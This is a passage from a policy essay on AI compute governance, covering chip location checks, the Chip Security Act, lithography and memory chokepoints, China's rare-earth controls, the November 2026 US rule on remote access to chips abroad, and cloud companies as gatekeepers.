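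A slow reply is less informative, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer could be as far as 4,000 kilometres away or in the next street on a congested network. The test can therefore show that a chip is where it should be, but can't by itself prove that anyone smuggled it. Cheating is difficult because a smuggler can easily delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that this method is harder to fake than GPS and, though far less exact, precise enough for export controls. Developers could add it to existing chips through software alone, and IAPS estimates that setting up the system and running it for several years would probably cost less than $1 million.

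In a more thorough assessment published by CSET in October 2026, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen considered five ways to check a chip's location: sending inspectors, having owners mail the chip in, having owners show it on video, using company inventory software, and having the chip report its own position with a timed signal. They found that only inspector visits and the timed signal were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

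They then compared these two in more than 10 million simulated scenarios that varied the assumptions about costs and smuggling. Inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than the signal. That is a strong result for a simulation, but it depends on how they modelled smugglers' behaviour, and nobody has yet tested the signal on a large scale against people who want to defeat it. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the signal method still has serious limitations and that inspections remain useful for following up its leads. He expects location checks to raise smugglers' costs, but says nobody can know how many smugglers this would deter.

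Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American company or belong to a cluster whose operator has ties to China. Somebody also has to investigate the alarms, and according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, BIS has so few resources for enforcement that stopping smuggling has been almost impossible.

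### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has diverted them. The department could choose the mechanism, which might be the timed signal or merely periodic inspections. It would also have to make companies report any chip whose location they cannot confirm.

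Rehman says she has no legal experience, but she makes two criticisms that seem sound. The first is that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrive. The second is that the deadlines have grown longer. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms, while the March version allows a year. The department also gets two years from enactment to study better mechanisms, and up to two more to require them if it chooses to. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, that requirement could come as late as December 2030.

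In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) reports his account and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. BIS already treats tracking as workable. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, it offers a special authorisation to foreign data centres that can verify their chips have stayed in the intended country, and it lists delay-based checks as one possible method.

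Security is a more serious worry than feasibility. A chip that responds to outside signals has one more part that hackers could attack, and *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026), a law journal article, criticises the bill on cybersecurity grounds. Nvidia has campaigned against "backdoors" and "kill switches", meaning hidden ways for outsiders to enter a chip or turn it off. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill expressly does not require kill switches or any mechanism that limits what a chip can do. That answers the fear of a remote off-switch, but whether location checks create new weaknesses will depend on the quality of the software.

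The bill's prospects improved greatly in early December 2026. Congress had begun investigating Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a package of chip bills, then led a public hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who denied sharing sensitive information. The House included three of the bills in its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Congress was expected to pass the measures within days. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

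Besides the Chip Security Act, the package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act on chip-making equipment. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the package would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. That would partly reverse the direction the administration took in January.

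### Controls inside the chip

Some researchers want chips to do more than report their location. A chip could also count the operations it performs, provide proof of what it has been used for, or stop working without a valid licence. These functions would help a government enforce a limit on training as well as a ban on exports.

Ansari sorted 20 such mechanisms, some inside the chip and some around it, into four levels of feasibility: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. He rated monitoring from outside the chip as the most feasible. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and officials can read a building's electricity meter. He considers both methods deployable now, though meter readings only for rough detection. Software that recognises AI training from its pattern of power and network use has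 reached 95% accuracy in tests with cooperative operators, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work.

Counting operations inside the chip requires research and development, in his rating. He compares three designs:

- **Many small locks.** Each chip would contain thousands of tiny circuits with an allowance of computation that shrinks with use. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. They would back each other up, but all of them would be physically exposed.
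- **One guard processor.** A separate processor in a tamper-proof case would watch everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect than thousands of circuits, but if it fails, so does the whole control. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations to help programmers find faults. Using these counters would be cheapest, but the chip's own control software can reach them, which makes this the weakest design against a determined owner.

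Ansari cites an estimate that full implementation would take 18 months to four years of development by leading chip companies, then four years for the new chips to spread widely. A programme that began now would therefore be fully implemented between 2032 and the end of 2034. Millions of older chips without such controls would still be in use, though they would gradually matter less as newer chips outperformed them.

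The history of computer security is a reason for caution about even these dates. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview from the time of GPT-4, Heim said that policymakers love hardware because they assume it will simply work. He added that securing the iPhone took years of work and that attackers with enough money can probably still break into it.

### Do the controls slow China or help its chip industry?

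The case for the controls depends on American chips being better than Chinese ones. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the US government should therefore keep the restrictions. On this view, selling advanced chips to China gives it chips that its own factories could not have made. The sales also weaken the US bargaining position, because a threat to withhold chips has little force after the buyer has stocked up.

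Opponents of the controls, including Huang, want to sell chips to China. They point to the revenue at stake, such as the $18 billion worth of H20s, some of which would pay for the next generation of American chips. They also argue that a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the customers and experience it needs to improve. Selling, they say, would keep Chinese developers dependent on American products.

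The evidence for that last claim is poor. China restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales again, so its government evidently cares more about having its own industry than about getting every available chip. Tang and Tran likewise find that the H200 decision does not seem to have changed China's drive to replace American technology. The 2022 controls may well have strengthened that drive, but if so, it seems too late to reverse the effect by loosening them now.

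Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from a British foreign-policy institute, makes the better case against relying on export controls. It argues that more efficient methods, weak enforcement and a growing black market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, though it doesn't call for abandoning the controls. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's government objects for different reasons, denouncing the bills now in the defence package as a threat to global supply chains.

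On balance, the controls seem to have given the United States a real advantage in computing power and a smaller, uncertain one in model quality. Better enforcement would probably increase both. Smuggled chips make up only about 3% of the world's computing power but a much larger share of China's.

### Does a control built for rivalry reduce danger?

The chip rules don't restrict what developers in the United States build, and abroad they apply based on where a company has its headquarters rather than how carefully it works. This makes sense if the main danger is that China will use AI for military purposes, but a company's nationality is a poor guide to the risk that its developers lose control of a system.

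The controls might still indirectly reduce the risk of losing control of AI. They limit how many companies can train the most capable models, and a longer American lead would give the leading companies more time for safety work. But the export rules don't require them to use the time that way, and the reason developers most often give for hurrying is fear of a rival.

Heim described a version aimed more directly at safety, in which the United States and its allies would supply chips only to countries and companies that followed agreed rules on their use. BIS's special authorisation for data centres abroad has the same structure, though its conditions so far concern diversion rather than dangerous training. Buyers would have little reason to accept the rules if China could produce enough good chips of its own, so if the current controls speed up Chinese production, they also make this approach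 less effective in future.

Smuggling is also a problem for safety, because limiting AI training worldwide would require knowing where the chips are, and several hundred thousand of them are now with owners who have good reason to hide them. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates have been smuggled could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about nine days if they were gathered in one place. They are scattered among many buyers, but even a tenth of them could do it in three months.

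For this reason, tracking may matter more for safety than the export ban. Rehman points out that the Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and that such records could later help verify a treaty. She regrets that the bill makes the records optional. Verifying a treaty on training would also require knowing what the chips are computing, and the on-chip meters that could measure this are still years from production.

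## The machines and factories that make AI chips

Smuggled chips are hard to find because so many chips are in circulation. But nearly all of them come from a few factories, so a government that controls the machines and parts those factories need can limit how many AI chips are made. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States already use such controls to hold back chip-making in China.

### The suppliers at each stage

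Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei design AI chips. Their engineers need software that arranges billions of transistors and checks that the circuit will work. Three companies dominate the market for this software: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in the United States. Chip design is a poor point of control because it takes skilled people and ordinary computers, and software is easy to copy.

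A chip factory, or fab, then prints the design on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and other machines etch the pattern into the wafer or add material. The fab repeats this for dozens of layers. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. ASML's EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light, while older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML and Nikon of Japan both make immersion machines.

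An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it working. Advanced packaging connects the memory to the processor.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Market share | Governments with most control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Most of the market between them | United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML | 100% | Netherlands, United States |
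| Contract manufacturing | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | 72.5%, 5.9%, 5.4% | Taiwan, United States |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18% | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, then ASE and SPIL | About 90% for TSMC | Taiwan |

TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives the manufacturing shares, and Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives the memory shares, both for the second quarter of 2026. The packaging figure is an inference from Akimitsu's concentration score of 8,100, which would result if one firm held 90% of the market.

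TSMC's share of AI chip manufacturing is probably higher than 72.5%, because that figure also covers simpler chips for cars and household goods. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to take 44% of a wider market that also includes companies making chips of their own design.

The memory stage has become less concentrated. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% of HBM sales, and Samsung has since more than doubled its share. On the index that Akimitsu used, the market's concentration fell from about 4,760 to about 3,910, still more than twice the level that American authorities call highly concentrated. Packaging may become less concentrated next. TSMC has raised its monthly capacity to 125,000 wafers, according to Zeng, but it still can't meet demand. SemiMedia, a trade news site, reports that the Taiwanese firms ASE and SPIL have been taking TSMC's overflow orders.

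### Why these controls outlast controls on chips

An AI chip is worth running for perhaps five years before newer ones make it a waste of electricity, while a chip factory, or fab, can operate for decades. If customs officers seize a million smuggled chips, the buyers lose about five years' use of them. If a government instead keeps out of the country the machines for a fab that would make a million AI chips a year, the country loses much more, because after its first five years that fab would have kept it supplied with about five million useful chips at a time for as long as it ran.

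New chips are also easier to track because they all come from a few known factories. Barnett considers this considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. He also notes that new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature, so a country that loses access to the machines can't quickly replace them.

Because these machines last so long, export controls on them are less effective if a government imposes them late. A lithography machine that reached China in 2024 may still be printing chips in the 2040s, whereas the chips that arrived that year will soon be obsolete.

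### The Dutch, Japanese and American rules

Under American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to China lapse in 2019, and it has not granted one since. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for equipment going to Chinese fabs that make advanced processors or memory, and for Americans who help those fabs. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced immersion lithography machines that September. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its controls. The controls cover HBM made in South Korea through the foreign direct product rule, which also covers TSMC's chips.

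Officials can control EUV machines more easily than chips because each machine is the size of a bus, has only a handful of possible buyers, and needs regular attention from ASML's own engineers. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that Washington believed one might be operating in China. ASML denied it, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The dispute was about one machine, while estimates of smuggled chips run to several hundred thousand.

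The rules leave a gap for immersion machines, because China bought many before the rules took effect and can still buy older models. A fab can use these machines to make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The MATCH Act, one of the chip bills before Congress in December 2026, would ban sales of all immersion machines to China. It would also cover support for machines already there and give allies 150 days to align their own rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026).

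US allies dislike the MATCH Act. The bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The bill may not pass this year, although Congress has tied it to the defence bill. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thinks the MATCH Act is too broad and needs amending first, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

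The ban on servicing is the most contested part. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, argues that it would give China what it most lacks. China has an estimated 350 immersion machines, worth over $25 billion. If ASML had to abandon them, a Chinese toolmaker could take over the maintenance, dismantle them part by part and collect the operating data that ASML uses to improve its designs, which even the fabs can't see now. The engineer favours continuing to sell China some machines, because a fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to try another supplier. Even Nikon, whose machines the engineer considers just as good, can't get them into advanced fabs.

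In *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, Zhang (2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also says the Act would speed up Chinese competitors. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it would probably say this whether or not it were true. Chinese rivals also began production while ASML was still selling to China, so continued sales have not kept them out of the market. The point about servicing is stronger, but Congress could address it by banning new sales and still allowing maintenance. That would limit the growth of Chinese capacity without handing over the machines already there.

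### What China can make for itself

By July 2026 China had begun producing its own immersion machines for limited commercial use, according to Li (2026) in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts China's output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML, and adds that China's EUV prototype has not produced any chips. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype of an EUV light source, one of the hardest parts of an EUV machine. The company expects mass production to take another three to five years, according to InternetUA's *Китай ще на крок ближче до чипової незалежності* (2026).

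SMIC currently makes Huawei's processors on imported machines, and it can make a lot of them. In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced lines would handle 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It thought 20,000 of those wafers would be enough to make millions of Huawei's Ascend processors each month. These are forecasts, and outsiders don't know how many of the processors on each wafer work.

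Memory is the tighter limit. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume yet. Huawei ships HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* that in early December 2026 Huawei asked prospective buyers of its Ascend 960DT to find their own HBM. Huawei probably would not have asked this if it had a choice.

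Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even counting processors fitted with stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, the figure might stay at around 1% through 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports expected revenue of about $12 billion for the year, up from $7.5 billion, but this mainly reflects strong demand from Chinese companies.

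The memory shortage will probably ease. HBM is a stack of ordinary memory chips (DRAM), and the Chinese company CXMT raised its share of all DRAM sales from 4% to 10% in a year, according to Counterpoint Research. In February 2027, Huawei's researchers are due to present a custom HBM design with a connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the current standard. Epoch AI expects the shortage to narrow through 2030, after which the weaker performance of Huawei's chips becomes the main limit. It thinks those chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years throughout.

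So the chokepoint should keep China well behind until about 2030, and possibly much longer if the engineer is right that China won't master lithography by then. Washington can shorten this period by allowing H200 sales to China, which get around the memory controls because every finished H200 contains HBM. McGuire calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

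A small share of a huge market can also be enough chips to be dangerous. If Nvidia makes ten million H100-equivalents in 2026, four per cent of that would be 400,000, enough to repeat the training of Grok 4 in about two weeks. Huawei's small share should therefore give little reassurance to a government worried about any model above a fixed level of ability.

### China's own chokepoints

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in products such as the strong magnets in electric motors. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences to export seven of them. Within weeks several carmakers ran short of magnets, and Ford and Suzuki briefly stopped some production. The US government responded in May by requiring licences for chip-design software going to China. It dropped that requirement in July, as part of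 a deal in which China agreed to allow more rare-earth exports.

In October 2025, China added five more elements to its export controls and, for the first time, claimed control over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips made on American equipment. Shortly before, the United States had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. After Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea, each side suspended its new measure for a year. China has since extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. China still requires licences for the original seven elements, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

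China has also suspended its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that the ban on sales to American military users still applies.

China's threats thus won concessions, though the controls on EUV machines and HBM stayed in place. Other countries could build mines and refineries within several years, much faster than anyone could copy ASML. But a magnet shortage stops car factories within weeks, while a ban on lithography machines takes years to do damage, and the faster threat can carry more weight in a negotiation. Both governments treated chip controls as something to trade, which is worrying for anyone who wants them for safety, because a safety rule that depends on an export licence could disappear in the next deal over magnets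 or soybeans.

### Who gets to hold the chokepoint

Most countries have no part in this supply chain or in setting its rules. Whoever controls it can decide which countries may build large AI systems, and may use that power for commercial or military advantage. The dispute over the MATCH Act suggests that even the Netherlands, home of the most important company in the chain, has trouble setting its own policy. In 2023 the United States Studies Centre, an Australian institute, found it reassuring that computing capacity was concentrated in democracies that follow the rule of law, but governments such as China's and Brazil's have less reason to be reassured.

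Barnett replies that a concentrated supply chain makes AI easier to govern and that governments should keep it concentrated. With few chip factories, inspectors have few places to watch and can leave the owners of laptops and phones alone. He would let chip-making equipment spread only to countries likely to accept inspections later.

Counting chips as they leave the factory costs ordinary customers almost nothing. Cutting production could affect them more, because AI chips are made in the same factories as other chips. According to TrendForce, TSMC's 5/4- and 3-nanometre lines were fully booked in a quarter when it made processors for both AI servers and new iPhones. A government that shut those lines would also harm phone buyers. Limiting only AI chips might help those buyers, since it would free factory space and memory for other products.

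The objection about power is harder to answer, because the controls give excluded countries a reason to build a second supply chain, and China is already building one. If it succeeds, inspectors will need Beijing's permission to enter some of the fabs they most need to visit.

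## Rented chips and data centres as points of control

A developer that can't buy good chips may still be able to rent them. With remote access, a customer in Beijing can send data and instructions over the internet to chips in a Malaysian data centre, then download the finished model. An early example is iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that the US controls of October 2022 barred from buying Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a Financial Times report that iFlytek could still rent A100s through third parties.

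In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre could therefore legally rent Chinese customers the use of chips that were illegal to ship to China. Tang and Tran call remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies trying to get around the chip controls.

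Congress has tried twice to close the gap. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The new bill would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, found support for it in both parties and resistance from industry groups and foreign governments. In November 2026 the administration issued a rule under BIS's existing powers.

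### The rule of November 2026

The rule took effect on 19 November as an "interim final rule", which binds companies at once while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this happen before.

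Its main part covers data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Computing power is significant above 12 million TPP, the measure of chip performance that BIS uses in its other chip rules. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries count as Chinese, as under the earlier chip rules.

BIS attached a condition to the chips instead of declaring that renting is an export. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know that the chips will serve such customers above the threshold. The condition stays with the chips after the sale. Suppose an operator in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data-centre industry, buys 2,000 H100s for Malaysian customers and later switches them to a Chinese one. The switch needs a licence, even if the operator bought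 the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the requirement, because the usual exception for products with little American content does not apply.

Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS (2026) had told genuine operators in its 31 May guidance that they did not have to stop using their chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of the new rule's claims about the legality of such earlier arrangements contestable.

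The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if someone files monthly reports on the shipments. BIS may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports or blacklisting companies.

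A contract manufacturer such as TSMC may not know who will use the chips it makes. An earlier rule told manufacturers and packaging firms to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they have good evidence otherwise. The new rule also gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is from an affected country and has no US approval.

Finally, the rule formally removes the control on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, officially BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The control required a licence to export the weights of private models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Its removal changes little in practice, because the government never enforced it and developers have commercial reasons to guard their weights. But the priorities are odd for anyone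 worried about dangerous models, because a data centre now needs a licence to give a Chinese company the use of a thousand H100s, while a developer no longer needs that special licence to export a finished frontier model.

### How much computing the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Reaching it takes fewer chips if they are faster. About 330 of Google's TPUv7 chips would be enough, if they are 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure too.

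This is tiny by the standards of frontier developers. Colossus 2 in Memphis has roughly 1,900 times as much computing power. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 760 of them would need about 21 years to repeat the training of Grok 4. They could still do serious work:

- In five months they could perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk".
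- In a little over an hour they could match the training of AlphaFold 2, the protein model, which took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations.

A Chinese company can therefore rent a useful cluster without a licence, but nothing close to what a frontier model needs. As worded, the threshold also appears to apply to all the Chinese customers at a site combined. If so, a data centre could cross it by serving a few dozen ordinary businesses that train no models.

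An operator might try to stay below the limit by spreading Chinese customers over several sites. To prevent this, the rule counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites that share resources and work over a network as one whole. Sites that are not linked can each serve up to 760 H100s' worth of Chinese demand. Separate sites are adequate for running existing models, since each copy works alone, but poor for training a large one, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. This part of the rule therefore seems well designed for its stated purpose of hindering the training of advanced models, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

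The exemptions fit that purpose less well. They cover recommendation systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users. These systems run on the same chips as language models, so an inspector who found 5,000 H100s used by a Chinese video app would have to determine what the chips were computing.

A bigger gap may be inside the United States. Because BIS applied its condition to exports and transfers abroad, the rule doesn't appear to cover chips that never leave the country. It would then not affect a Chinese company that rents chips from a data centre in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap, since Tang and Tran say it aims to bring foreign use of chips in American data centres under export control. But IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends widening the Senate text's definition of cloud services, which it warns is too narrow.

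### The first weeks in Southeast Asia

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026.

Lenders reacted before the rule was published. On 13 November, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). A former manager of one project said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). He explained that operators had booked electricity years ahead and set aside half of it for Chinese clients. These are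 the impressions of a few people in a nervous month, and a property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become choosier but had not left.

On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company accused of diverting chips, and six related firms, including Speedmatrix. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. If the report is right, a location check would have found nothing wrong, and only Speedmatrix's contracts would have shown that Alibaba was using the chips.

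Malaysia told data-centre operators to obey the American rules and refuse service to the seven firms. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies that use their ties to Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

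The rule will probably leave Chinese developers with less computing power, but it probably won't reduce the world's total, because demand for advanced chips exceeds what TSMC can package. Chips that don't go to Johor will go to someone else, quite possibly an American frontier developer.

### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

A rule on remote access depends on the companies that rent out the chips, since they decide who gets an account. Some advocates of compute governance would use these companies for safety as well as trade policy. They propose requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, report very large training runs to the government, and cut off customers who break the rules.

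Reporting is relatively easy because a cloud company bills by the chip and the hour, so it can calculate the most that any customer could have computed without reading the customer's data. For example, 20,000 H100s rented for 60 days can perform about 10²⁶ operations. The company can't tell from the bill whether a customer was training a model or running one, but it can identify the few who rented enough computing power to be worth asking.

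One reason to rent chips to a rival rather than sell them is that the owner keeps the chips, can see roughly how much the customer uses, and can cut the customer off within minutes. A smuggled chip may be impossible to recover. The advantage of renting ends once the model is trained, because the customer can then download the weights and run them elsewhere.

The United States has tried to impose the first two duties. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly because he was worried about hackers who rented American servers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 built on this. According to *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024), it aimed to find out whether foreigners were using American data centres to train AI models. In January 2024, Commerce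 proposed a rule that combined the identity checks with reports on large training runs by foreign customers. It had not finalised the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, though he left his own 2021 order in place.

Since then, customer checks have come in through export licences. BIS's January 2026 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* opened the way for H200 sales to China and requires buyers to check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Under the November rule, data centres, chip factories and exporters are expected to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. These checks concern the customer's nationality rather than what it trains, so a reckless developer from a friendly country would pass them.

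Privacy is the objection Bernabei and colleagues take most seriously. They ask who would do the checking, how the government would keep the information safe, and whether handing it over would expose personal data or trade secrets. Any competitor would value a list of who is training what, and on how many chips. They suggest collecting very little, such as whether a run has passed a set size, and never the training data. That answers much of the objection for reports on training runs, but helps less with ownership checks, which require a customer to reveal its investors. Cloud companies would also bear costs. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advises them to expect closer scrutiny of customers and records of individual transactions.

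France's AI Commission said that Biden's order would reinforce American dominance by slowing AI development abroad. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that the Remote Access Security Act would also limit innovation in the United States.

Customers who dislike the checks may switch to foreign cloud companies, especially if only American ones must carry them out. But these customers still need good chips, and practically all of those are subject to American export law wherever they are. The November rule relies on that law to bind a Malaysian cloud company as well as Amazon. Customers will be able to leave more easily if Chinese cloud companies can offer enough Chinese chips.

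I would add a limitation that no customer check can fix.

Some frontier developers own their data centres, so no outside cloud provider can report them. xAI built Colossus for itself, and Google is both a cloud company and a frontier developer. Other developers may rent from their own investors. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so each would lose money by cutting off a major customer. In these cases, a government would need to inspect the data centres or regulate the developers directly.

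### The building

Satellite images and electricity use can reveal the largest data centres, which makes them suitable for enforcing a rule about frontier training, but they are useless for enforcing the November rule. A cluster of 760 H100s needs about one megawatt, while Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to Mustaffa. Nobody could pick out such a cluster from the air or from an electricity meter, so a rule about small clusters has to rely on contracts and customer records.

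A government can also block new data centres. A large one needs land, planning permission, water and a grid connection, and in the United States local officials control many of these. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, partly to give democratic institutions time to catch up with AI.

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures across ten states to restrict construction in various ways. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

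Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. A developer can address these reasonable complaints without changing what it trains. Moon (2026), in *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers*, reports that more than 200 companies have signed the Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a non-binding promise to shield consumers from higher electricity prices. If the companies keep that promise, recycle their water and run on clean power, much of the local opposition could fade while the risks from advanced AI stay the same.

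### Do local limits slow AI or move it?

The clearest precedent is Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and relaxed the pause in 2022. Developers built across the border in Johor instead, which helped create the industry that the November rule now threatens. Training is especially easy to move, because a model's users don't need to be near the chips that trained it.

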